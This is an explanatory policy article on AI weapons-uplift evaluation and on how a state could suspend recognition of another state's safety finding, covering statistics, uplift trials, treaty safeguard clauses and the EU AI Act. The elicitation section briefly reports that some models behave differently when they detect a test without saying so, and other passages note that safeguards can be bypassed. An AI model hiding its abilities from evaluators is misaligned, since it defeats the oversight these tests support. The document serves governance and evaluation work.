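# Suspending recognition of a foreign AI safety certificate after weapons uplift is found

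## What it means to recognise another state's weapons-risk finding

A state recognises another state's weapons-risk finding when it accepts that state's written conclusion about how much an AI model helps people make or use weapons, and relies on that conclusion instead of running its own test. The state whose body tested the model and issued the finding is the certifying state, and the state that relies on the finding is the recognising state. Governments have long done something similar for electrical goods, aircraft and secure IT products, often under mutual recognition agreements, in which each side accepts the other's tests, inspections or certificates. No such agreement appears to exist for AI weapons risk as of December 2026, so any account of the duties it would bring is inferred from those older fields.

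Recognising another state's finding is attractive because few states could test every advanced model themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of AI companies, puts the specialist workforce for safety evaluation at probably a few hundred full-time staff, in a handful of non-profits and government-backed institutes. Access to the models is also scarce. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before release, has no legal power to make companies share them. The US government for a time asked American developers to withhold their models, but had dropped that request by October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

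### How evaluators measure weapons uplift

Weapons uplift is the extra ability a person gains from an AI model to make or use biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons, compared with what that person could do without the model. Even alarming answers give little uplift if they only repeat what any library holds. But a model may give considerable uplift without revealing any secrets, if it helps a novice past the mistakes that usually stop novices.

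The cheapest test is a set of questions, some multiple choice and others open-ended. For the open-ended questions, experts write a rubric that sets out what an answer must contain, and a second AI model often uses it to mark the answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of public testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to check a sample of these marks against human judgement. Question sets measure knowledge, so a high score doesn't show whether anyone could complete the work.

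Proxy tasks come closer to the dangerous work itself. They are harmless tasks that need similar skills, and evaluators use them because they cannot safely have a model or a volunteer attempt the real thing. Their weakness is that they still differ from the real task. The Network also warns that evaluators who decide to automate their marking tend to drift towards whatever a machine can mark easily, and can end up measuring a convenient proxy instead of the ability they set out to measure.

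Only a trial with people measures uplift directly. In a human uplift study, researchers randomly assign participants to work with the model or without it, for instance with only an internet search, and give everyone the same tasks. If 30% of those with the model finish a task and 20% of those without it do, the measured uplift is 10 percentage points. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 16 practitioners, reports problems of method at every stage of such studies, along with some emerging remedies such as standard libraries of tasks. Published accounts also often omit important details of method for safety reasons, which makes it harder for a foreign government to decide whether to believe the result.

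Shared guidance is weakest on the methods that a weapons-risk finding most depends on. The Network's document, completed by its members in July 2026, covers automated tests. It leaves out human uplift studies, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results. The US national standards agency, NIST, is working on guidance for evaluating uplift, and *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a first public draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US administration's name for AI.) Two states that wanted to recognise each other's findings today would therefore have to settle much of the method between themselves.

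### Elicitation, and why a low score cannot prove safety

A model's first answers rarely show everything it can do. Elicitation means drawing out its full ability in a test through better prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. Evaluators try one change at a time, note its effect, and keep what helps. They must then score the model on questions they did not use for tuning, because they may have fitted their prompts to the tuning questions. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests exploring with two to five items, tuning on 70 to 80% of the full set, and keeping the remaining 20 to 30% unseen for the reported score.

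Many other conditions can change a score while the underlying model stays the same. Extra reasoning time generally raises it, as does counting the best of several attempts. Serving the model in compressed form to save money may lower it. Safeguards also lower it, because refusals earn no marks, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to record whether they left the safeguards on and to justify the choice. Some models also behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, and a model may detect this without mentioning it. The AI Security Institute describes the science of testing a whole AI system, with its tools and surroundings, as still unsettled.

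A finding can only concern a certified version, meaning the exact model, settings and safeguards that the evaluators tested. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, recommends that evaluators distinguish the harmful abilities a model has in itself from the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. This distinction matters because "no serious uplift" can truthfully describe either a weak model or a strong one behind a good filter, and in the second case it stops being true once someone gets round the filter.

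Success in a test is also stronger evidence than failure. A success shows that the model can do the task under those conditions. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the evaluators prompted it badly, gave it too little computation or met a refusal. Even a well-run test can't rule out a low success rate. Suppose a model fails the same task in 100 independent attempts. The highest success rate *p* that still fits this result at the usual 95% confidence solves (1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, which gives *p* of about 3%. If the model's success rate is 3%, a user who can try 100 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

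A careful finding of no serious uplift means that particular evaluators, using particular methods in a limited time, did not get one version of the model past the agreed threshold. This is useful, but it gives much weaker assurance than a certificate that a kettle will not give its owner an electric shock. A state that recognises the finding accepts that weaker assurance.

### What a recognising state takes on

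In its narrowest form, recognition means that a state accepts one result. Its officials read the report on one version of one model, ask any questions they have, and decide to rely on it. That decision covers only that version, so they would review the next model separately.

A state goes further when it accepts a laboratory, because it agrees to rely on whatever that laboratory concludes within an agreed field, including future findings. (Trade law uses the term conformity assessment body for any laboratory or agency that tests whether a product meets a requirement.) Officials have to be satisfied with the laboratory's staff, methods and independence from the developers, but they may never study a particular model themselves. A state goes further still when it accepts a whole oversight system. It then trusts the certifying state's regulator to choose and supervise the laboratories, notice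 mistakes and remove laboratories that fail.

Wider acceptance saves more testing, but it also means that one error can affect more of the results a partner relies on. Suppose State A's laboratory misjudged one model because it gave every model too little computation. A partner that had accepted only that result would have one finding to reconsider, while a partner that had accepted all the laboratory's results would have reason to doubt everything it certified in the same way.

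The best-developed proposal for AI is *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, March 2025), which sets out how the EU's AI Office and the British institute could work together. It classes recognition of results as collaboration, the closest of its four levels of engagement. Consistent accreditation of those who develop evaluations, and clear policies on who evaluates which systems, belong to a looser level at which each side merely adapts to the other. But the paper says collaboration suits matters that are minimally sensitive and raise no information-security concerns, and it recommends that each institution work separately where an evaluation needs sensitive information or special access to a model. A weapons-risk finding usually needs both, so by these criteria it is among the hardest results to recognise, although it may be the one that small states most need from someone else.

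Their table contains a partial solution. The two sides would align their methods for measuring risk, so that each could recognise the other's measurements, but each would set its own thresholds according to domestic priorities. The recognising state could then accept a weapons-risk score and judge for itself whether the score is low enough, but only if it had a detailed report. In its post *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department, ISED, sets the standard at enough information for others to understand a result, trust it and use it responsibly.

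No existing text defines which powers and responsibilities a state keeps when it recognises another state's AI finding. By analogy with product safety, the prudent reading is that the state accepts only a conclusion about the certified version. Under this reading, it has not promised to admit later versions and remains responsible for protecting its own population.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

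The most important recent text is the Paris Declaration, also called the Paris Call, which leaders and company chiefs signed on 9 November 2026. The list of signatory states soon grew. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, and notes that the text remains open to endorsement. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the signatories do not include the two countries that build most of the leading models.

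Signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, with shared technical standards and tools. The framework focuses particularly on misuse in the cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. Signatories agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standardised format and to create a shared public repository. They also commit to sharing information and providing early warning, and they describe rapid alert systems as essential.

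All of this would help a recognising state, because common methods let it interpret a foreign score and an alert could bring the first news that a finding was wrong. But the signatories promise to publish only non-sensitive material, so much of any weapons-risk report would probably be left out, and on alerts they go no further than "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". In the Declaration, the word "recognized" refers to safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. The signatories do not undertake to accept one another's findings, so there is no procedure for suspending acceptance. They also did not agree on shared limits for risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks teeth.

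Seven weeks earlier, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The leaders ask companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new international institution. None of these requests concerns recognition or its suspension.

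The partnership that Britain and Canada renewed on 13 October comes closer to addressing recognition. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will work on interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". This covers practices rather than findings about named models. The governments plan only to explore coordinated evaluations, and the announcement contains no duty to accept a result and no way to suspend one. Unlike the Paris signatories as a group, the partners have a confidential route for sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

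The only binding legislation that leaves room for such recognition is the European Union's AI Act. Under Recital 127, the EU should facilitate mutual recognition of assessment results wherever the assessing body is based, provided that the body meets the Act's requirements and the EU has concluded an agreement to that effect. The recital adds that the Commission should actively pursue such agreements, but a recital explains a law and creates no duty by itself. The operative provision is Article 39, on conformity assessment bodies in third countries, and it also depends on an agreement. The Act's rules on assessment bodies belong to its chapter on high-risk AI systems, such as AI in medical devices, while general-purpose models, the kind that raise the question of weapons uplift, have their own chapter and supervision regime. An EU agreement on weapons-risk findings would therefore probably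 need more than Article 39 as it stands.

None of the four texts requires a state to recognise a weapons-risk finding, and none provides a way to suspend recognition. Qiao and colleagues treat recognition as a later step, to "gradually explore" after joint evaluations and exchanges on method. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they surveyed had reasonably stable arrangements on a broad indicator that combines certificate recognition, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement.

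### Model M

In a hypothetical case, State A and State B agree on a test of 100 proxy tasks and treat a model that solves fewer than 50 as giving no serious weapons uplift. State A's laboratory tests Model M, which solves 31, and State A certifies it. State B recognises the finding without running its own test and lets its companies and public use the model. Nine months later, State B's laboratory tests the version of Model M then in use, which solves 62.

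The second score, 62, is twice the first and well over the threshold of 50, but it does not yet show that State A made a mistake. A model with a 31% chance of solving each task on any one attempt will score about 31 if the evaluators allow one attempt per task. If they allow two and count the better, the expected score is 1 − 0.69², or 52%, and with three attempts it is 67%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so repeated attempts would raise the score less in practice. Even so, a threshold of 50 has no fixed meaning until both states agree on the number of attempts, the amount of computation, the tools and the state of the safeguards. The score of 62 also comes from the version in use nine months later, which may not be the version that State A certified.

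## Confirming that the uplift is real

Before State B tells State A that its finding no longer holds, it needs to know that Model M's score of 62 is genuine and that the score belongs to the model State A certified. No existing agreement prescribes how to check this for weapons uplift, but evaluators' ordinary practice suggests starting with the check that takes the least work. State B can restrict the model while the checks continue.

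### The first checks

State B should first establish exactly which model it tested. If it has the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, it can compute a hash of the file, a short string that changes if anything in the file changes, and compare it with a hash in State A's report. But many leading models run only on their developers' servers, so an outside tester sees a product name and has to ask the developer which weights, instructions, tools and filters were in use during the test.

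State B should also ask to test the certified version. If that version scores about 62 as well, State A's finding is in doubt. If it scores about 31 and only the newer version scores 62, State A may have been right about the model it tested. A recognition agreement would have to require developers to keep the certified version available for this test.

State B's laboratory then repeats its test with identical settings. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one run might score 62 and the next 57. Several runs show how much the score varies. Repetition can't reveal a mistake that the laboratory makes every time, such as using a faulty answer key, so a second team should also run the test from the written protocol and mark the answers without seeing the first team's marks. If its score is very different, the protocol may be incomplete. This wouldn't be surprising, because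 evaluators have only begun to settle on common methods for making such tests valid and reproducible, as NIST noted in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

State B then needs a baseline for measuring uplift, such as a search engine or a different AI model that anyone can already use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which the AI company Reflection used the second kind of baseline. Novices wrote plans for a dangerous biological task with either Reflection's Beam model or a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift, but with so few participants and one extreme outlier, the trial could easily have missed a modest difference.

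Comparing a new model with a rival model shows how much the release adds to the existing risk, but not how much either model helps compared with a search engine. If every developer used its rivals as the baseline, the total risk could rise steadily while each new model appeared to add almost nothing. State B should report both comparisons, starting with whichever one State A used.

State B also has to record whether the safeguards were on or off in every run, because if State A tested with them on and State B with them off, 31 and 62 could both be correct. Safeguards may do little even when they are on. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices used a range of leading models with safeguards in place, and 89.6% of participants still reported little difficulty getting information that could serve either research or weapons.

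### What chance can explain

Model M's scores come from only 100 tasks, so luck alone could move them. If a model solves a proportion *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. For the score of 62, the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38/100), or 4.9 points, and the interval is about 52 to 72. For the score of 31, the standard error is 4.6 points, and the interval is about 22 to 40. The 31-point gap between the scores has an interval of about 18 to 44, so luck is a poor explanation for it.

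The interval for 62 also stays just above the threshold of 50. A score of 58 would have had an interval of about 48 to 68, so State B could not have been confident that the model had exceeded the threshold. NIST's draft guidance recommends that evaluators report such intervals instead of treating scores as absolute, according to Executive Gov, a trade publication.

These calculations assume that the 100 tasks are independent random draws from all the tasks that matter. In practice, test-writers choose tasks that are safe to set and practical to mark, and those tasks tend to come in families that need the same skill. Suppose the 100 tasks form 20 families of five, and a model always solves either all of a family or none of it. The test then gives only as much information as 20 independent tasks, and the interval for a score of 62 widens to about 41 to 83. With a milder correlation of 0.5 within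 each family, the interval is about 46 to 78, which also includes 50.

NIST's guidance on statistical models for AI tests, as Executive Gov describes it, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. A weapons-risk finding is about the wider population. NIST tried its methods on 22 leading models and three popular benchmarks, and showed that the methods can estimate how hard each question is and how much each source contributes to the variation. But no statistical method can make up for a type of task missing from the test.

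### From test scores to what people can do

A high score on proxy tasks means that the model can produce good answers, but a novice would still have to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and do the work by hand. Two February 2026 studies of roughly the same generation of models show how much this can matter.

In an on-screen study, Zhang and colleagues gave 57 biology novices difficult written and programming problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI models as with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting everything the models could provide.

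*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the question in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off.

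The main measure was completion of three core tasks, which 4 of 77 people (5.2%) managed in the AI arm and 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet arm. More of the AI arm succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI arm was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

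The trial was too small to settle whether AI raised the success rate. Its designers had expected about 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it, a gap that 75 people in each arm would have been enough to detect. The actual rates were far lower. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the change only about 36% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require more than 300 people in each arm, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions.

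Even so, the trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, as one of its organisers wrote for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. Four new leading models came out while it was running. The organiser proposes large trials perhaps twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are still a good guide. Between those trials, the organiser accepts relying on quick tests only where a developer can still tighten a model's safeguards after release. State B could not expect a large trial to finish before it had to decide what to do about Model M.

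Hong and colleagues' result is also a poor guide to later models. Their participants mostly used systems from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and 40% of those in the AI arm never uploaded an image for the models to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

A second look at the records strengthens that warning. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task, joining pieces of DNA. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI arm as requesting the right materials, but many of them had requested wrong ones too. Judged by what they finally used, only 29 had a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%, rather than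 the 21% implied by the original count. Some of the failure that looked like clumsiness may therefore have come from bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, but they did not run a new trial with people. It is reasonable to expect greater uplift from newer models, though nobody has yet confirmed it in a laboratory of this kind.

The largest newer trial covers planning only. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 non-experts to write plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. Some used an unreleased model from the start, some used only a search engine, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts who didn't know which plans had involved the model found expert-quality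 instruction in some of the model-assisted work in every field, from 19% in the biological scenarios to 69% in the chemical ones. But only the radiological plans showed material uplift over a search engine. Their share of expert-quality instruction was 68%, almost the same as in the chemical scenarios, so the quality of a model's answers was a poor predictor of uplift.

These figures don't belong on a single scale. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratories, and recommends reporting results separately for each group of users. Trained people may gain less from a model in relative terms, but a small improvement could matter more when they already have specialist colleagues and equipment, which a trial with novices can't measure.

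### How false alarms arise

A score can jump suddenly because the test leaked. If the tasks or close copies of them appeared online during the nine months, the developer may have accidentally trained the newer version on them, and its score of 62 could come partly from memory. State B can check by writing 100 new tasks of the same kind and difficulty. A score near 62 on these would make memory an unlikely explanation, while a score near 31 would suggest that the model had memorized the original tasks. Leaks can also affect studies with people. A few of Zhang and colleagues' participants found questions from two public tests posted online in full, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of the tests early.

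Lenient grading has a similar effect. Suppose an AI marker wrongly accepts three in ten failed answers. A model that solves 45 of 100 tasks will then score about 62, because the marker passes 16 or 17 of its 55 failures. The usual human check on a sample of marks should catch this if the experts don't know which version of the model wrote each answer. Rodriguez and colleagues' recount, which lowered the total from 56 to 29, shows that a loose criterion can distort even a careful study.

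The baseline can also be wrong, especially if nobody measured it. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 68.8% of novices in the AI arm succeeded at growing cells, but so did more than half of those in the internet arm. An evaluator who looked only at the AI arm and assumed that novices rarely succeed would have reported a very large uplift.

### How much proof is enough

Gupta and colleagues offer a useful standard of proof because they set it before collecting any data. An improvement counts as material uplift only if it is statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple comparisons, which guards against chance results, and equals at least 10% of the measure's range, which excludes effects too small to matter. Both conditions have to hold for plans written with the model from the start and for plans revised with it. Expert-quality answers alone do not meet the standard,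 but they are a reason to investigate further.

A rule this strict prevents false alarms but misses some real uplift. In the chemical scenarios, the model's help with the operational side of revised plans came close to the threshold but did not count as uplift. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and missing a real weapons risk could do far more harm than withholding a product for a few months. The 10% figure is also a judgement, and two states could reasonably choose different figures.

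State B could try to prove either of two claims about Model M. The narrower claim is that the certified version fails the test the two states agreed on. To prove it, State B needs a second team to reproduce the score under the agreed conditions, with an interval that excludes 50 even after allowing for related tasks. The wider claim is that Model M actually helps people make weapons, and the best evidence for that is a trial with people. State B can prove the narrower claim much sooner, and it would be wise to accuse State A of nothing more until it has better evidence. The division into two claims is an inference from evaluation practice.

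### Sharing the evidence with State A

State A will want to see the evidence, which may include the answers that make the model dangerous. Published studies show how much researchers can disclose without releasing those answers. Gupta and colleagues reported their design, thresholds and ratings, but left out the attack plans. Hong and colleagues described their harmless tasks in detail, but only after an advisory board with experts in biosecurity, virology and national security had assessed the risks of publication and authorised it.

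State B could begin with a similar summary that gives the version, the date, the state of the safeguards, the number of attempts, the computation allowed, both teams' scores and the baseline. It should also explain which threat the test represents. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, includes a sample text that specifies the attackers' training and budget, the obstacle they face and why the test is a fair proxy for overcoming it. Such a summary gives almost no help to anyone trying to build a weapon.

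State A already has the 100 tasks, because the two states agreed on them, so it can rerun the test on its own premises with State B's settings and read the answers there. If it still gets about 31, State B's prompts may explain the difference. The prompts are more sensitive, because anyone who obtained them could use them to get dangerous help from the model. State B could let a few security-cleared specialists from State A read the prompts and answers in a secure room, re-mark a sample and leave without copies. It could also send State A a hash of the complete record on the first day, so that State A could later check that nobody had altered the record.

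Some governments already have a channel for sharing the sensitive part, as Britain and Canada do through the Five Eyes. Others would need to agree on a channel, and name the people cleared to use it, when they sign the recognition agreement.

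## Restricting the model at once under a safeguard clause

A safeguard clause is a treaty provision that lets a state restrict a dangerous product at once, even if the product is certified. Such a clause would let State B restrict Model M because of its score of 62, before the repeat tests are finished and before State B has formed a view about State A's laboratory. The provisions described here are existing law for other products or for AI in general, and how they would apply to Model M is an inference.

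### The clauses in two transatlantic agreements

The United States and the European Community signed the *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement* in 1998, with annexes for six fields, including telecommunications equipment, recreational boats and medical devices. Under Article 15, each side keeps the right to choose its own level of protection. Its regulators may also take "all appropriate and immediate measures" once they ascertain that a product may compromise the health or safety of people in their territory, or may fail a requirement that an annex covers. They can withdraw the product, ban its sale, restrict its movement, start a recall or stop imports. The regulator must then inform its counterpart and the other party within 15 days and give its reasons.

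Because the clause refers to what a product *may* do, a regulator has to establish a possible danger but doesn't yet have to prove actual harm. It also doesn't have to show that the certificate was wrong when the laboratory issued it. A challenge to the laboratory itself falls under a separate article on suspension. State B could therefore announce that the current version of Model M scored 62 on its test, and add that it makes no finding about State A's work.

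The FAA's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the European Community* lets the two sides accept each other's approvals of aircraft and parts. Article 15 allows immediate measures "necessary to eliminate or minimize any derogation of safety", meaning any loss of safety. The party that acts must inform the other as soon as practicable, and no later than 15 days afterwards, but the article does not require it to give reasons.

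An AI agreement could combine the aviation text's requirement to act quickly with the 1998 text's duty to give reasons, but it would need some changes. The 1998 clause protects people in the regulator's own territory, but someone in State B could use Model M to plan an attack in a third country. The 15-day limit is also too long for a model on sale in both states, because people in State A face the same danger until State B tells their government. One day would be more sensible. Neither clause sets an end date for the restriction, so the partner has reason to fear that a temporary measure will become permanent.

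### Urgent measures under world trade rules

Most states also belong to the World Trade Organization, whose Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade limits the technical rules that members may impose on products. Ordinarily, a member planning a rule with a significant effect on trade must publish a draft, give other members time to comment and leave a reasonable interval before the rule takes effect. Article 2.10 allows a member to skip these steps when urgent problems of safety, health, environmental protection or national security arise or threaten to arise. The member must then immediately notify the others through the WTO Secretariat, name the products and the urgent problem, and take written comments into account. Article 5.7 allows the same for testing procedures, which would matter if State B required its own test before Model M could return.

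Urgency shortens the procedure, but the other limits still apply. State B could not treat State A's models worse than similar models from State B or other countries, or restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim such as national security. It would also have to drop the rule once the reasons for it no longer existed.

These rules may not apply to Model M. The agreement covers goods, and a model accessed over the internet looks more like a service, which comes under a different WTO agreement with its own exceptions for protecting life and security. An order against one named model may not even be a "technical regulation". In a 2001 ruling on asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body remarked that a measure consisting only of a ban might not qualify as one. State B would still lose little by sending an urgent notice, as long as it contained nothing useful to a weapon-maker.

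### The EU's procedures after the 2026 amendment

If State B belongs to the European Union, its powers depend on whether it wants to restrict a model or a system. The AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model, which is the trained network, from an AI system, which is a product built around it, such as a chatbot. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, changed who supervises many of these systems. It did not change the wording of the risk procedures for systems (Articles 79 to 82) or of the Commission's powers over models (Articles 88 to 94).

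The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out the ordinary procedure for systems. If a national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale, has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk, it evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does too little, the authority restricts or bans the system on its national market and notifies the Commission and the other member states without undue delay. The notice must identify the system and its supply chain, describe the alleged fault and the risk, state how long the measure will last, and include the company's arguments. The procedure has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*.

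The Commission and the market surveillance authorities of other member states have three months from receipt of the notification to object. If none does, the measure counts as justified. If one does, the European Commission's *Article 81* requires the Commission to consult the authority and the company, and to decide within six months of the notification. If the Commission upholds the measure, every member state must restrict the system. If it rejects the measure, the state that imposed it must withdraw it. For practices that the Act bans, the limits are 30 days to object and 60 days to decide. Governments outside the EU cannot object themselves, so a non-EU State A would have to persuade a member state or the Commission to object on its behalf.

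Article 82 lets an authority demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people (text in RGPD's *Compliant AI systems which present a risk*), whereas Article 79 requires a finding that the system breaks the rules. Article 82 is closest to State B's position because it doesn't require anyone to have done anything wrong. But the Act's rules for classifying systems as high-risk, as amended, start to apply only in December 2027 and August 2028, so authorities can make little use of Article 82 before then.

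The amendment makes the most difference for a chatbot whose seller also trained the underlying model. Under the revised Article 75, only the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises systems that come from the same company or corporate group as their model. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and certain systems provided by police forces and banks. Otherwise, a national authority that suspects a breach must send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. It has all the powers of a national authority and could act much faster, but the Act does not require it to.

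The Commission also has sole authority over general-purpose models themselves. It can demand documents from the developer under *Article 91* of the AI Act. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate the model directly, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. *Article 93* lets the Commission request that the developer reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding, which might be the quickest way to get better filters.

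These articles contain no equivalent of the three-month objection period and do not give individual member states emergency powers over a model. A government that could not wait for the Commission might turn to its national security law, which the Act leaves to member states. It is unclear how far such law would justify blocking a commercial chatbot.

### What a state can do to a model

The mildest useful restriction limits who may use the model, for example to companies, hospitals and universities that have identified each user. This excludes anonymous novices and keeps much of the model's economic value. It doesn't stop a trained insider or someone who has stolen an account.

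State B could instead ask the developer for stronger filters. The European Union's amending regulation lists possible safeguards against a different harm, sexual images made without consent, and most of them would also suit weapons risk. The list includes training the model to refuse, checking prompts and answers, restricting use and detecting abuse. Filters disrupt ordinary users least, but they can let dangerous information through, as most novices in Zhang and colleagues' study found. State B should therefore repeat its own test with the new filters before relying on them.

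If only the newer version of Model M exceeds the threshold, a less disruptive option is for the developer to go back to serving the certified version in State B. Users would lose nine months of improvements but keep a working product. This would also imply no criticism of State A, because it restores the version State A certified.

Blocking access is broader. The developer can refuse connections from State B, or State B can order its network operators to block the service. Either takes effect quickly, although a determined user can route traffic through another country. A recall is the most complete measure. It works well where the developer runs the model on its own servers, because the developer can stop serving that version everywhere. Where customers hold copies, a recall depends on the developer knowing who they are and on each customer deleting the model.

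None of these measures can retrieve published weights. Anyone who downloaded them can keep using and copying them without the developer's filters. State B can still ask hosting sites to take the files down, forbid cloud companies on its territory to offer the model, and stop businesses and public bodies from using it. These steps deter casual users but have little effect on a careful attacker. The state could also ask the developer not to publish a stronger successor.

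After that, most of the remaining protection comes from measures outside the model. For biological risk, State B could screen synthetic DNA orders more strictly and alert laboratory suppliers. For cyber risk, it could speed up patches for the software that the model is good at attacking. These defences take longer to build than a filter, but they also protect against other models and attackers abroad.

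### Warning other governments

A restriction in State B does not affect users elsewhere, so an early warning to State A and other governments may prevent more harm than the restriction itself. The 1998 agreement provides some of the procedures for such a warning. Each party names contact points for every field, either side may mark parts of what it sends as confidential, and neither may publish information about an ongoing investigation. On the day it acts, State B could send a short notice of its test result, the restriction and its end date, and send the fuller evidence later.

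The United States and China began to set up a channel of this general kind in September 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, leaving out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Less than a week later, the two governments announced "a bilateral communication channel", for "SI incidents" in the American text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). They also agreed to a regular dialogue, with the next meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before that meeting, Bessent said the two sides would also share testing methods (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

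On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what either side must report or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack. It is doubtful that a revised weapons-risk finding would count as an incident, because a laboratory can discover uplift before anyone misuses the model. A recognition agreement could remove this doubt by making any score over the agreed threshold reportable, even before anyone repeats the test.

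### When a restriction is worth its cost

Suppose that restricting Model M for a week does 1 unit of harm, in lost work and sales, and that a week's use of a dangerous model does 20 units of expected harm. Let *p* be the chance that the finding is right. Restriction does 1 unit of harm whether or not the finding is right, while leaving the model on sale does 20*p* units on average. Restriction therefore does less expected harm when 20*p* is greater than 1, which means when *p* exceeds 5%.

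A single test can easily raise State B's estimate that Model M is dangerous above 5%. Suppose 50 of 1,000 certified models are dangerous. If State B's test flags 80% of the dangerous ones, it finds 40. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the 950 safe ones, because of leaked questions or lenient marking, it adds 95 false alarms. A flagged model then has a 40 in 135 chance of being dangerous, or about 30%. State B would probably be wrong about Model M, but leaving the model on sale would cause an average of 6 units of harm a week, compared with 1 for restricting it.

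If the model is dangerous, the same figures imply that State A's population loses about 43 units over 15 days of silence and nearly 350 over four months of waiting for an answer from the AI Office.

The simple rule assumes that the restriction prevents all the harm. If it prevents only a share *s*, the threshold rises to 1/(20*s*). A filter that stops half the harm is worth a full unit a week only if *p* exceeds 10%. For published weights, where a domestic ban might prevent a tenth of the harm, the threshold is 50%. A state might then reasonably skip the ban and put the effort into defences.

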